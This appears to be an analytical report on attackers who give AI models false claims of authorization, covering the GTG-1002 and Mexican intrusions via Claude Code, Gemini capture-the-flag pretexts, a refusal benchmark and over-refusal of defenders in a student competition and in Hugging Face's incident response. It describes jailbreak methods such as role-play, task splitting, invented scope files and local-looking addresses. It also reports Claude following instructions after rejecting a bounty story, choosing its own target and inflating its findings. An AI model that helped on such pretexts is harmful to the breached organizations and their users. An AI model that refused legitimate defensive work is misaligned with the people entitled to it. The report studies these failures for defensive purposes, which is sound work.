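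Claude Code did 80 to 90 percent of the hands-on work, at times at several operations a second. People chose the targets and approved the major steps, such as moving from a scan to a break-in or deciding which data to take. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while its operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results.

Anthropic says that the operators had to convince Claude to take part and that role-play was key, but it doesn't describe any specific request that Claude refused. Once Claude was working for them, it hindered them mainly by exaggerating. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries, so people had to check what it found.

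The pretext of security testing explained the early steps of the attack better than the later ones. In one database theft, Claude created an account that would let the intruders back in, downloaded the user records and sorted them by their value as intelligence. A tester would have no reason to sort a client's data that way. These tasks were evidence against the operators' story, although splitting the work may have kept Claude from seeing all the evidence together.

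The attack went on for so long that Anthropic's monitoring eventually flagged it. Over the next ten days the company determined its extent, banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organizations and contacted the authorities. Logan Graham, who heads Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, told members of Congress that before deceiving Claude, the group had used its network infrastructure to get around the company's safeguards and detection, according to IAPP's *US House subcommittees explore cybersecurity implications of AI, quantum computing*.

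Afterward Anthropic improved its classifiers for cyberattacks and began prototyping systems to detect autonomous attacks earlier. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) reports that Anthropic's most capable models now have safeguards that block some requests outright, such as requests to develop ransomware or steal data in bulk. The company is also developing ways to recognize an agent that is chaining many steps of an attack together. Most of these changes concern what the agent is doing, which Anthropic can observe, and none requires Claude to get better at judging whether a user is lying about a client.

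### Doubts about Anthropic's account

CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* reported that several outside experts questioned parts of Anthropic's account. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces, such as network addresses, that let other organizations look for the same intruder. He added that the techniques were all off the shelf. Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the attack but wrote that outsiders still couldn't tell which tasks AI had accelerated or how often people had to step in.

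Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, thought it odd that Chinese state hackers would choose a closely monitored American model when they could have built something private. She suggested that they wanted people to notice.

Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that the company had shared indicators privately with technology firms and research labs. He also agreed that the attack was not fully automatic, since people built the software around Claude, which was the hardest part. He estimated that the campaign would have taken a team of about ten without Claude.

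These criticisms are mostly about how autonomous the attack was and who was behind it. They give little reason to doubt that the operators lied to Claude, but Anthropic is the only source for that claim because it hasn't published the conversations. The story embarrasses Anthropic because strangers fooled its model, but it also serves the company's interests by making the model sound able to do the work of ten hackers. The doubts about capability are weaker now that a newer model has taken over the UK AI Security Institute's Zero Energy network without human help, though that doesn't show how much Claude did in September 2025.

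### The supposed bug bounty

The evidence from Mexico is better because outsiders obtained the conversations. Between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026, an intruder used Claude Code to break into Mexican government systems. Researchers at Gambit Security, an Israeli startup, found the attacker's records exposed online while testing new ways to track hackers (Claims Journal, 2026). The records covered 34 sessions, in which 1,088 prompts led to 5,317 commands, according to Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026).

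Gambit published its first findings in February and a technical report in April. The targets included the federal tax authority, the national electoral institute, several state governments, Mexico City's civil registry and the water utility in Monterrey. Gambit says the attacker took about 150 gigabytes of data, including documents related to 195 million taxpayer records. Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* reports that Claude carried out about three-quarters of the remote hacking activity.

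The hacker told Claude that the work was for a bug bounty. Claude was suspicious from early on, and the claim became less believable when the hacker asked it to delete logs and command history. Claude objected that "in legitimate bug bounty, you don't need to hide your actions", and that bounty hunters have to document what they do. This was good reasoning because, although Claude couldn't check whether the hacker had permission, it could recognize that the request didn't fit how honest testers behave.

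After Claude objected, the hacker stopped arguing and gave it detailed written instructions instead, which it followed. Gambit found that getting past Claude's guardrails took about 40 minutes. SC Media reports that the successful requests still presented the work as authorized security research, so the hacker may have kept claiming permission even after the argument that exposed the claim.

Claude kept refusing some requests throughout the campaign, questioning whether the work was legitimate and asking for evidence of authorization. The hacker had no genuine evidence but could move on to the next request. Thousands of commands still ran, which suggests that Claude was judging many of the requests separately. A human tester who had caught a client lying about a bounty would presumably have stopped working for that client.

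Even a real bounty could hardly have covered all these targets, since the federal tax authority can't authorize testing of a city's water utility. The list of targets also grew during the attack. Curtis Simpson, Gambit's chief strategy officer, said the hacker asked Claude where else to look for government identities, which a tester with an agreed scope would have no reason to ask.

At the water utility, Claude added a target of its own. Dragos, an industrial security firm, examined more than 350 files from the intrusion and found that the hacker had shown no earlier interest in industrial equipment, according to its report *AI in the Breach*. The hacker had asked Claude to survey the utility's office network. Claude came across a server that linked the office network to industrial systems, decided it was an important target, and tried a long list of passwords on it. None worked, and Dragos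 found no sign that the hacker reached the industrial systems. An agent that took the bounty story seriously should have checked whether the bounty covered that server before trying any passwords.

The hacker also used OpenAI's models. Gambit said that ChatGPT advised the hacker on moving through networks and on the risk of detection, while OpenAI said that its tools had refused the hacker's attempts to break its rules. Both statements could be true if the requests that succeeded looked harmless. Much of GPT-4.1's work was analyzing data from 305 servers, which it turned into 2,597 reports, and people don't usually need to claim authorization when they ask a model to summarize a file.

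Some of the alleged victims deny being breached. The electoral institute said it found no breach, the state of Jalisco said only federal networks were affected, and SC Media reports that the tax authority also dismissed the claim. Gambit had a reason to seek attention, because it released its findings alongside news that it had raised $61 million. Its count of victims has also changed. Security Affairs' *Claude code abused to steal 150GB in cyberattack on Mexican agencies* gives ten agencies and a financial institution, while the April report gives nine agencies.

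However, Anthropic and OpenAI both banned accounts over the case, and Dragos, which was helping Gambit, examined many of the files itself. It seems safe to conclude that the hacker used Claude to break into Mexican public bodies. The reported size of the theft relies more heavily on Gambit's word.

Anthropic told reporters that it had investigated Gambit's claims, disrupted the activity and banned the accounts. It added that Claude Opus 4.6, then one of its newest models, included probes that can interrupt misuse. The bans came too late to protect the data and may not have ended the operation. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, links the Mexican case to a group of attacks that was still active in June 2026.

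### The supposed exercise

The Gemini case is smaller, but it comes closest to showing the effect of a pretext alone. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (November 2025) describes a hacker linked to China who asked Gemini, Google's AI model, to identify weaknesses in a system the hacker had already compromised. Gemini declined to give a detailed answer. The hacker then asked again while posing as a player in a capture-the-flag exercise, and Gemini provided information that could help someone exploit the system.

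The hacker seems to have learned from this. Google says the same pretext turned up over several weeks in requests for help with phishing, exploiting particular software, and web shells, which are small programs that let an intruder control a web server remotely. Google doesn't name the targets or say whether Gemini's answers led to any break-ins.

Google points out that the hacker's questions would have been harmless if a real player had asked them. In the Mexican case, the request to delete logs conflicted with that hacker's story, but a real player might well have sent the messages Google describes. Gemini was also giving advice, apparently without a connection to the target, so it could not detect that the supposed exercise was running on someone's live system.

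Google disabled the hacker's accounts and other assets, and trained its classifiers and Gemini to refuse this kind of help. This probably makes Gemini less useful to people who really take part in these exercises, and Google acknowledges it is still trying to balance usability and security.

An Iranian state group tried a similar approach, telling Gemini that it needed help with a university project or an article on security. The group then carelessly exposed itself by asking for help with a script that contained the address of its malware's control server and an encryption key. Google used these details to disrupt the group's wider campaign. The model only had to answer a question about a script, but Google's investigators could compare the script's contents with what they knew about the group.

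### What the lie added

In the Gemini case, the model refused before the claim of authorization and helped after it. The claim may have changed the model's answer, but models don't always answer the same request the same way, and the second request may have differed from the first in other ways. Measuring the claim's effect would require sending the same requests many times with and without it, as researchers have done in controlled tests.

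In the GTG-1002 campaign, it is harder to separate the effect of the claim from that of the task-splitting. Anthropic emphasizes the role-play, but it also says that the individual tasks looked legitimate. If a task looks innocent by itself, as a simple network scan might, a model will probably do it without being told anything about a client. The claim would have mattered more for tasks that still looked suspicious after splitting, such as trying stolen passwords on one system after another. The two methods probably worked best together, because splitting hid the overall attack and the story about a security firm accounted for whatever still looked wrong.

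Persistence makes the claim less important. Suppose that a model agrees to a certain request 10% of the time without a claim of permission and 20% of the time with one, and that each attempt is independent. These numbers are invented. For an attacker who asks once, the claim doubles the chance of success. For an attacker who is willing to ask 20 times, the chance of succeeding at least once is already high without it:

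1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88% without the claim

1 − 0.8²⁰ ≈ 99% with the claim

The claim still helps the attacker, whose first success comes, on average, on the fifth attempt with it and on the tenth without it. The attacker therefore receives about four refusals first instead of nine, so the developer has fewer chances to notice.

In practice the attempts aren't independent, because attackers learn from each refusal. The Mexican hacker changed methods after Claude rejected the bounty story, and the hacker who used Gemini kept the exercise story because it had worked. A developer can make it harder to keep trying by treating repeated refusals as a warning about the account. That would have been reasonable in the Mexican case, where Claude had responded that the user's instructions didn't fit a real bug bounty.

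My best guess from these cases would be too strong if it gave the lie most of the credit.

It probably made the attackers faster and less conspicuous, but attackers this patient and skilled would have gotten a lot of help without it.

### Newer cases

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers cases the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Several of the hackers it describes had something more convincing than a false story.

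Some attackers used stolen API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use a model and let the developer know whom to bill. Activity on a stolen key appears in the developer's records under the rightful owner's account. One French-speaking activist used only stolen keys to attack European political parties, media and think tanks for a month, mixing the traffic with that of the keys' owners. The activist got into at least 14 of 42 targets. Criminals linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters used a key from one victim for about three weeks to attack others. If the key belongs to a company with a good record, the attacker benefits from that record without having to claim anything. Banning the account also cuts off the legitimate customer.

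Others had experience in security. One of the people behind the ShinyHunters attacks claimed to have collected genuine bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that this person had broken into and extorted. If that is true, this person could have shown a model proof of having worked with the victims. In a separate spying operation against roughly fifty organizations, Anthropic identified two of the operators as undergraduates at a Chinese university. One had interned at a security company and was interviewing for an offensive security job at another, so a background check would have shown a plausible young professional.

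Another criminal, who stole data from hotel booking and financial platforms, organized the work much like a penetration test. The attacker kept a scope file for each target, had agents retest their findings, and merged the results into a report. The targets' owners had not agreed to the scope files, so an agent that stayed within them would not have protected anyone.

Criminals can also buy software that makes the false claim for them. Check Point Research describes EvilTokens, a phishing service whose software tells the AI models behind it that they are doing authorized security work. Customers don't write this claim and can't see it. Inventing such a claim once took some thought, but EvilTokens supplies it, so its presence doesn't indicate how skilled the user is.

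### How common these pretexts are

None of these companies' reports gives a useful count. Guru and colleagues studied the largest published sample, 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They classified what users did with Claude according to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalog of the techniques attackers use against their targets. For example, users of 560 accounts developed malware, and users of 54 moved between machines inside a network with Claude's help. The catalog isn't designed to record what attackers tell an AI model about permission. The sample also wasn't random, because the researchers chose accounts with enough detail to classify.

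The cyber chapter of Anthropic's September report does not include a count of pretexts. Anthropic chose the cases because they were notable or new, and warns that they "aren't typical misuse", so the chapter probably omits ordinary crimes that involved a common pretext.

These reports cover only attackers who were caught, so they would miss a quieter attacker who told a believable story and secured their server. Check Point Research found that every operation in its review came to light because the attackers made mistakes or an AI developer was monitoring them, never because of the victims' defenses. GTG-1002 kept up its attack long enough to trigger Anthropic's detection, and the Mexican hacker left records where strangers could find them.

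The published cases also leave out failed attempts. If someone falsely claims to have a contract, gets a refusal and gives up, there is no intrusion to investigate, so the cases can't be used to estimate how often the lie works. They may also exaggerate how often models object to it, because refusals can help a developer notice an account, and a pretext that succeeds on the first attempt produces none.

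Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable and Mythos models in the period the September report covers. It also says Mythos has safeguards that greatly reduce its ability to carry out harmful cyber tasks. This is encouraging, but Anthropic can report only the misuse it detects.

Developers could fill part of this gap from their existing records. They could count how often users of banned accounts claimed to have permission, and compare that with the rate in a sample of security customers whose work they have verified. This would still miss attackers who weren't caught, but it would replace the invented frequencies in the earlier calculation with measured ones.

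## A benchmark of when security agents refuse

Researchers can measure how much a user's wording affects refusals by sending models many similar requests under controlled conditions. Jones and colleagues, from Carnegie Mellon University and the AI security company Gray Swan AI, came close to doing this with eight models. Four refused at least 99% of plainly worded requests to attack a dummy web page at a real-looking address. When the requests described a professional security test of a realistic website, six of the eight refused at most 5% of them.

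### The three tiers

Jones and colleagues presented the benchmark as a poster at ICML 2026, a major machine learning conference. It has 29 challenges, all involving government, healthcare, the power grid or transport. For 20 of them, the researchers built a web page with a security flaw and asked an agent to find and exploit it. Each page has an easy version, which contains the flaw and little else, and a medium version, which looks like part of a real organization's website and lets the agent browse the rest of the site.

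The other nine challenges make up the hard tier. The agent examines a feature of a live public website, such as a login form or a parking reservation tool, and writes a plan for testing it. The instructions forbid it to attack anything.

One automated judge scores each run for skill, meaning whether the agent found the flaw and showed how to exploit it, and another scores whether the agent refused. In the medium and hard tiers, a third scores awareness, meaning whether the agent looked at its surroundings before deciding to help. The separate scores let the researchers tell a model that refuses from one that tries and fails, and a refusal based on the target from one based only on the request.

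The targets are American, and the researchers didn't want to settle how a foreign model should treat them, so they tested only models from US companies. Each model attempted every challenge five times, running with full autonomy in Codex, OpenAI's software for coding agents.

The challenges involve only nine organizations, and six of the 20 planted flaws are in one discussion forum for a nuclear plant. The results therefore cover fewer distinct situations than the number of runs suggests.

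### Refusals fell as the targets became more realistic

The table shows how often each model refused. The last column shows how often the model correctly identified a hard-tier target as a live site when the researchers asked.

| Model | Easy tier, real-looking address | Medium tier | Hard tier | Hard-tier sites recognized as live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 62% | 13% | 92% |
| GPT-5.1 Codex Max | 100% | 21% | 0% | 98% |
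| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 80% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 99% | 5% or less | 0% | 75% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 85% | 0% | 0% | 95% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 0% | 0% | 73% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13% | 5% or less | 0% | 60% |
| Nemotron Super 120B | 3% | 5% or less | 4% | 44% |

Jones and colleagues count the easy-tier refusals as errors, since an attack on a dummy page harms nobody. GPT-5.1 Codex Max gave the same one-sentence apology every time. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 explained their refusals by citing the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and describing the dummy page, which they had judged by its address, as a "real production website".

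The researchers also calculated a usefulness score for this tier by multiplying a model's success rate at finding flaws by the share of requests it didn't refuse. Gemini 3.1 Pro came first with 74%. It refused 13% of requests, so its success rate must have been about 85%:

0.85 × (1 − 0.13) ≈ 0.74

The researchers attribute its lead to a general tendency to refuse less, not to a better understanding of its surroundings. That tendency would also make it more useful to an attacker.

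In the medium tier, the researchers wanted agents to look at the site, realize what it was and then refuse, but this happened in only 18 of 800 runs. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.1 Codex Max refused 83 times between them, but the agent had first worked out what the site was in only 16 of those runs. An immediate refusal serves the organization that owns the site just as well, but a model that refuses because of the address will also turn away a tester working on a private copy of the site.

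The hundreds of medium-tier runs without a refusal were all mistakes only if one accepts the researchers' own proposed rule that agents should never attack targets in these four sectors. A tester employed by a grid operator might send the same instructions and reasonably expect help. But the contrast between the tiers is a problem even without that rule. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused every request to attack a dummy page but none to attack what looked like part of a power company's website, a result that no sensible policy about targets would produce.

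The hard-tier figures are less alarming than they look because the agents only had to write a plan and wait for approval, without breaking into anything. Jones and colleagues largely attribute the low refusal rates to this setup. They rightly argue that the plans are still dangerous because a person, or a model with weaker safeguards, could carry them out.

The models also may not have noticed during the task that the sites were live. To get the figures in the last column, the researchers cut off the record of each run after the agent first loaded the site, then asked the model whether the target looked like a live site or a test. Claude Opus 4.5 answered correctly 95% of the time and never refused, but it may not have considered the question until the researchers asked. The judge's awareness scores were 91% or higher for seven of the eight models, but they don't establish whether the models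 noticed either, because agents had instructions to start by exploring the site and a high score partly reflects following them.

### What the models took for permission

When a model had helped, the researchers asked it why. In the hard tier, the most common reason by far was that the instructions contained a scope and rules of engagement. Models often gave the same reason in the medium tier, and many said they had explicit authorization. But nothing in the instructions proved that the owner had agreed to a test. A scope describes the limits of a permission, and anyone can write one without having that permission.

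In the hard tier, 69% of the explanations mentioned a defensive purpose that the user hadn't stated. The weaker models treated being called security researchers in the instructions as enough justification.

Claude Opus 4.5 was the only model to acknowledge that the user might misuse its work. It apologized for having helped and asked for documents proving authorization, but the user already had the help, and Jones and colleagues note that such documents are easy to forge. Claude models also commonly said that users without authorization should disregard their help, which an attacker has no reason to do. The researchers call concerns raised after a model has helped "quite worthless".

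These explanations are weak evidence of why the models helped. A model that has to justify a finished task can give a plausible reason even if that reason didn't influence it. Some models seem to have done this, since the explanations often cited a defensive purpose that no user had mentioned.

The refusal rates are better evidence, but they don't isolate the effect of the professional wording, because the instructions also differed between tiers in other ways. In the easy tier, the researchers told agents to exploit any flaw as fully as they could. In the medium tier, they restricted the attack to one feature and asked for a report, partly to keep agents away from the rest of the real site. A model might have refused less often because the request sounded authorized, or because it sounded less destructive. Separating these explanations would require testing the plain wording on the realistic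 sites and the professional wording on the dummy pages.

In one demonstration in the paper, Claude Opus 4.5 refuses a plain request to attack a well-known website, and the researchers then get past the refusal by restructuring the request. This supports their view that wording matters, but a single example can't show how often restructuring works.

Even with this uncertainty, a drop from 100% refusals to none is hard to defend, because attackers can easily copy professional wording. Developers had also been warned. The researchers point out that some of the eight models came out after Anthropic had described how the GTG-1002 operators posed as security testers.

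Saying more about permission doesn't always help the user. In another of the paper's examples, a user claims to be a security engineer at the organization that owns the target, and Claude Code refuses because it can't verify this. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) found that claims of authorization can make refusals more likely. This may be because a scope reads like ordinary work instructions, while a direct claim of permission draws the model's attention to whether the claim is true.

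The second weakness is that models gave a website's address more weight than what they could see on the page. Jones and colleagues presented the medium-tier websites both under their own names and at addresses that looked local, as if the sites were on the user's own machine. The content of the pages was much the same in both cases. When asked about the target after first loading it, models identified it as live between 25% and 98% of the time under its own name, but only between 0% and 15% of the time at a local-looking address.

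Habits from training may add to the confusion. The Gemini models sometimes found a flaw on an apparently live site and then kept looking for a flag, as if in a capture-the-flag exercise.

### Checking the target before deciding

Jones and colleagues propose that agents base refusals on the environment as well as the request. An agent would first examine the target, for example by reading its certificates and page content, to work out what kind of system it is. It would then weigh the user's stated intent and decide whether to help.

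This would help against some lies. The hacker who told Gemini that a compromised system was part of an exercise was making a claim about the target, and an agent connected to that system might have found real customers' data there. An agent could also recognize a harmless practice server at a famous address and stop refusing people who use it legitimately.

Inspecting the target would be much less useful against someone who falsely claims to have a contract. Companies hire testers to attack live systems, so an agent should expect to find a live system whether the contract is real or invented. The GTG-1002 operators didn't need to disguise their targets, because their story about working for a security firm already explained why Claude was looking at real companies.

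The benchmark results also suggest that agents mostly lack a rule for what to do after they inspect a site. In the hard tier, GPT-5.1 Codex Max recognized 98% of the sites as live and refused none of the requests. Better inspection wouldn't have changed those answers unless the model also treated a live site as a reason to stop or ask for proof of permission.

Inspecting a system can be risky, because mapping a target is the first stage of an attack. Loading a public page or reading a certificate is harmless, and any visitor's browser does both. But if an agent can't identify a system that way and scans it for more clues, it is already testing the system without knowing whether it has permission. An agent that follows this proposal needs a limit on how much it may inspect a system before deciding whether to proceed.

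The user may also control what the agent sees. An attacker can make a live target look like a practice system, and the results for local-looking addresses show that crude disguises already work. Developers could train models to give page content more weight, but a determined attacker could then alter that content.

### Red, yellow and green targets

Jones and colleagues suggest sorting targets into three categories when permission is impossible to verify. Agents should always refuse to attack red targets, which are systems in government, healthcare, the power grid and transport. They should always help with green targets, which are clearly fake, such as exercise servers and dummy systems on the user's own machine. Everything else is yellow, and whether agents should help depends on the context. The researchers present this as a starting point and want policymakers, security professionals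 and AI developers to refine the boundaries.

The model refuses requests in the red category no matter what the user claims, so lying about permission doesn't help. In the Mexican case, nearly all the reported targets were government bodies. Under this rule, Claude would have had grounds to refuse as soon as it recognized the first one, without deciding whether the bug bounty was real. The rule is also consistent with the earlier calculation about a hospital network.

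But the rule would also shut out testers working for those organizations. Iowa's courts are part of the government, as are the federal agencies whose defenses CISA's red teams test. Hospitals and grid operators need to find their weaknesses at least as much as other organizations do, and attackers who use open-weight models could ignore the rule. A ban that a developer could lift for approved tests would do less harm. OpenAI's November 2026 announcement, *GPT‑6 Cyber*, already presents defending critical infrastructure as one use of a specialized security model.

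Agents would also have trouble telling which targets are red. One of the benchmark's hard-tier targets is a Massachusetts water authority's payment page, which has a payment service's address. An agent that went by the address might treat it as an ordinary business. Like Iowa's courts, the water authority might also lack the power to permit the test.

The list also leaves out some obvious targets. GTG-1002 targeted government agencies, which are red, but also banks, chemical manufacturers and technology companies, which are yellow unless someone extends the list. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that most security work is yellow. For that work, an agent still has to decide how far to believe the user, without guidance from the three colors.

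The green category carries a different risk, because always helping with exercises gives attackers a strong reason to make real targets look like exercises. Models already mistake live sites at local-looking addresses for test systems at least 85% of the time. "Always allow" is safe only if something more reliable than the model's impression confirms that the target is fake.

### Refusals in newer models

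Developers publish some refusal figures for newer models, but these are hard to compare with the benchmark or with each other. Developers measure safety privately and against their own standards, as CTC Sentinel (2026), a journal published at West Point, points out. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran the Zero Energy tests in its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) with the cyber safeguards off, so they don't provide comparable refusal figures either.

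OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares GPT-6 Astra's 91.5% refusal rate on jailbreak prompts with the rates of four other models. GPT-5.5 Thinking refused 57% of the same requests, GPT-5.6 Sol 59%, GPT-6 Sol 79.8% and GPT-6 Luna 87.5%. The comparison favors the newer models because OpenAI had other AI models write the prompts to defeat earlier models. But half the prompts came from an attacker model that OpenAI hadn't used in training, so the improvement probably isn't just memorization of familiar tricks.

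A model that scores well on this test might still do badly on the benchmark. It could learn to spot jailbreaks and still accept Jones and colleagues' prompts, which read like normal instructions for a security job.

If the model's refusals were the only safeguard, an attacker who made ten independent attempts, each with an 8.5% chance of success, would still succeed at least once about 59% of the time. OpenAI also tests the model against repeated attempts, counting it as successful only if it resists all of them, and reports that GPT-6 Astra improved on earlier models.

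The improvement was not steady. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI found the two GPT-6.2 models less resistant to jailbreaks and adjusted which high-risk requests they refuse. He says this only partly fixed the problem.

The system card for GPT-6 Astra also shows how much completion rates can depend on the user's account. With standard access, the model completed 2.4% of tasks that involved creating a proof-of-concept exploit (a working demonstration that a flaw is real). With Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's access tier for vetted defenders, it completed 92%. On red-teaming tasks, the rate rose from 7.4% to 76.9%. If the safeguards hold, a user with standard access can't get the same result just by pasting in a scope.

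OpenAI says it trained GPT-6 Cyber to stay within the scope that researchers set. That should help when an honest tester's agent comes across someone else's system, but not when an attacker sets the scope.

Several newer models also refuse more legitimate work. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious cyber requests in Claude Code much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more harmless ones. OpenAI warns that some of GPT-6 Luna's high scores on jailbreak tests may reflect a tendency to refuse requests in general. OpenAI also says its safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol block about ten times as much potentially harmful cyber activity as those for earlier models. These safeguards also get in the way of harmless users, so OpenAI lets people retry a blocked request on a less capable model.

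Anthropic has eased one restriction in Claude Fable 5.1, whose safeguards allow users to look for vulnerabilities in source code. The safeguards otherwise aim to block the same risky dual-use requests as Fable 5's. Reading code doesn't touch anyone's live system, so accepting more risk here is sensible, although the change also helps someone who has stolen the code.

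## Defenders refused in a student competition and after the Hugging Face break-in

When a model wrongly refuses a defender, usually nobody outside the conversation finds out, but two cases from 2026 became public. In a study of a student competition, models refused people who said they had permission more often than people who didn't mention it. In July, commercial models refused to help Hugging Face analyze the logs of a break-in at the company.

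### The competition

In the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, US student teams defend live computer systems while professional red teams attack them. Campbell and colleagues at the data company Scale AI collected 2,390 one-message requests for help from the competition and measured how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B refused them. All three models date from 2024, so their refusal rates are weak evidence about current models, but how a model reacts to a true claim of permission still matters.

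The models refused 291 requests, or 12.2% of the total. Claude refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 6.6%. The researchers count all of these as errors because the students had permission to defend the systems.

They then searched the requests for 11 attack words, such as "exploit" and "payload". They also searched for stated authorization, such as naming the competition or mentioning the blue team, which is the defending side.

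| Wording | Refused with it | Refused without it |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vocabulary | 30.5% | 11.2% |
| Stated authorization | 21.8% | 11.6% |
| Stated authorization, in requests with attack vocabulary | 50.0% | 28.7% |

To test whether the claim itself caused the extra refusals, the researchers had a language model remove it from requests and keep the technical content. The refusal rate on the same tasks fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. If the rewriting changed nothing else, the claim accounts for about eight points of the ten-point gap in refusal rates between requests with a claim and those without, and differences between the tasks account for the other two.

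### Why a true claim could hurt

Campbell and colleagues suggest two explanations. The model may treat a justification as a sign that the request is sensitive, since people rarely explain why they are allowed to ask an innocent question. Or the model may have learned to associate the wording with jailbreaks, because attackers often pose as security researchers.

The second habit would make some sense if few honest users mention permission, and in the competition few did. The published rates allow a rough estimate. If n is the number of requests with a claim, then

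0.218n + 0.116(2,390 − n) ≈ 291

This gives an n of about 135, or 6% of the requests. The earlier calculation with invented numbers supposed that 40% of honest users mention their authorization. Keeping its other assumptions, that 2% of users are attackers and 20% of attackers claim permission, but using the competition's 6%, the result is quite different:

P(attacker | claim) = (0.20 × 0.02) / (0.20 × 0.02 + 0.06 × 0.98) ≈ 0.06

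The claim now triples the risk, from 2% to 6%, instead of halving it. Students under attack are probably more rushed than professional testers and explain less, so the 6% may not apply to other users. Even a tripled risk wouldn't justify refusing to help someone configure a firewall, because an attacker would gain little from the answer.

### Weaknesses in the evidence

The researchers used keywords to label the requests, and some of the labels must be wrong. Their list of authorization phrases includes "our network", "our system" and "defender". A student who wrote "our network" may only have been describing the problem, and "defender" could refer to the antivirus program built into Windows. The researchers kept PowerShell, a Windows tool, from matching the attack word "shell", but they describe no such exception for Defender.

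They also detected refusals by keyword, counting any answer that contained a phrase such as "potentially malicious", which a helpful answer about a suspicious file could easily include. Three of the researchers checked 200 answers by hand and found refusals in 35% of them. The software found refusals in 50% and disagreed with the researchers on 20%. So about 35 of the 100 answers the software flagged were not refusals, and it missed about five that were.

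If those error rates held for all 2,390 answers, the false alarms and misses would roughly cancel out, and 12.2% would be about right. The breakdown by task is less trustworthy. By this count, the models refused 43.8% of requests about system hardening, which means closing off weaknesses in a computer's settings, but only 34.3% of requests about malware. Good advice on hardening often explains what an attacker could use a setting for, and the phrase "could be used for" also counted as a refusal.

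A bigger problem is that students may have mentioned permission mainly when they were asking for something that sounded bad. Attack vocabulary doesn't explain the gap in refusals, since the published rates imply that among requests without it, the models refused roughly 19% of those that claimed permission and 11% of the rest. But a request can sound alarming without using any of the 11 words counted as attack vocabulary. Campbell and colleagues also trained software to predict refusals. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.572 using only attack vocabulary and stated authorization, and 0.827 using a numerical summary of each request's meaning. What the students asked for clearly mattered a great deal, and it may have differed between students who mentioned permission and students who didn't.

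The 50% figure is the study's most striking and least reliable. The published rates imply that only about ten requests contained both attack vocabulary and a claim, and the models refused five of them. A true rate from about 20% to 80% could easily produce that result.

The rewriting test is better evidence because it compares versions of the same request, but it rests on a drop from about 29 refusals to about 18. The researchers say that models had refused the requests they rewrote. If they reran only those, the number of refusals could not rise, and part of the drop would come from models that happened to answer differently the second time. Resending the original wording would have measured this effect, but they don't report doing so.

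Their published example has another problem. A student wanted a tool that would try default passwords on every web application on a network, to train people for a competition tryout. Llama refused. In the rewritten request, the competition became a "challenge" and the purpose became improving the user's own skills, and Llama helped. The new version still included an innocent explanation, so it doesn't show what happens when a user gives none. The student was also asking for an attack tool, and caution about that could be reasonable even in a competition.

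The study is fairly good evidence that mentioning permission didn't help these students. It is weaker evidence that it hurt them.

### The opposite result with agents

In the agent benchmark by Jones and colleagues, models refused far less often when requests were worded professionally. They conclude that there are two "universal methods" for getting past the models' refusals: adding a scope and rules of engagement, and making a real site look local.

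The two studies differ in several ways that could explain this. Campbell and colleagues tested single chat messages, while Jones and colleagues tested agents. Developers train agents to carry out long instructions, and a scope looks like part of such instructions. The agents also ran on much newer models, but newer models aren't simply more willing to help with attacks, since half of those in the benchmark refused nearly every plainly worded request.

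The most likely explanation is the kind of claim the user made. A student's mention of the blue team raises the question of whether it is true, while a scope seems to presuppose permission and makes the user look careful. Claude Code's refusal to help the user who claimed to work for the target's owner fits this explanation. One example is weak evidence, but neither an older model nor a chat setting can easily explain that refusal, because Claude Code was an agent running a recent model.

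If this is right, models are more likely to refuse honest users who briefly state that they have permission, and more likely to help attackers who invent a page of terms. Linder and colleagues told their experts to ignore stated intent when labeling requests. By that standard, neither claim should have affected the models' responses.

Researchers could settle most of this with an experiment that gives each model the same technical task with no authorization claim, with a bare claim and with a detailed scope, both in a chat and as an agent. They would need to repeat each version many times on each model. Neither study kept the technical task fully identical.

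The answer matters to companies that run defensive agents, because they often write in the system prompt that the agent is authorized. Campbell and colleagues warn that such statements could make refusals more likely. A person can rephrase a refused request, but an agent may fail and still report the task complete.

### Hugging Face's attack logs

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, ran into refusals during a real attack. AI agents broke into its systems over a weekend in July 2026. The agents were OpenAI's and were taking part in a test, but Hugging Face didn't know that when it began to investigate.

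The intruders had left more than 17,000 recorded events. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company used its own AI agents to reconstruct the timeline, find out which credentials the intruders had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. The evidence was tedious to sort through. Rob T. Lee, who co-wrote a post-mortem of the incident, wrote for SANS, a security training organization, that it included the attacking agents' monologues and stray test code that looked like rootkits, programs that hide an intruder's presence. Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies.

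Hugging Face first tried to analyze the logs with commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests, which included real attack commands and exploit code. The company complained that these safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". PromptArmor's *How OpenAI Hacked Hugging Face* quotes a later technical account in which Hugging Face named the models as Claude Opus and Fable and said that they had refused "a large part" of the work. The models presumably did some of the work.

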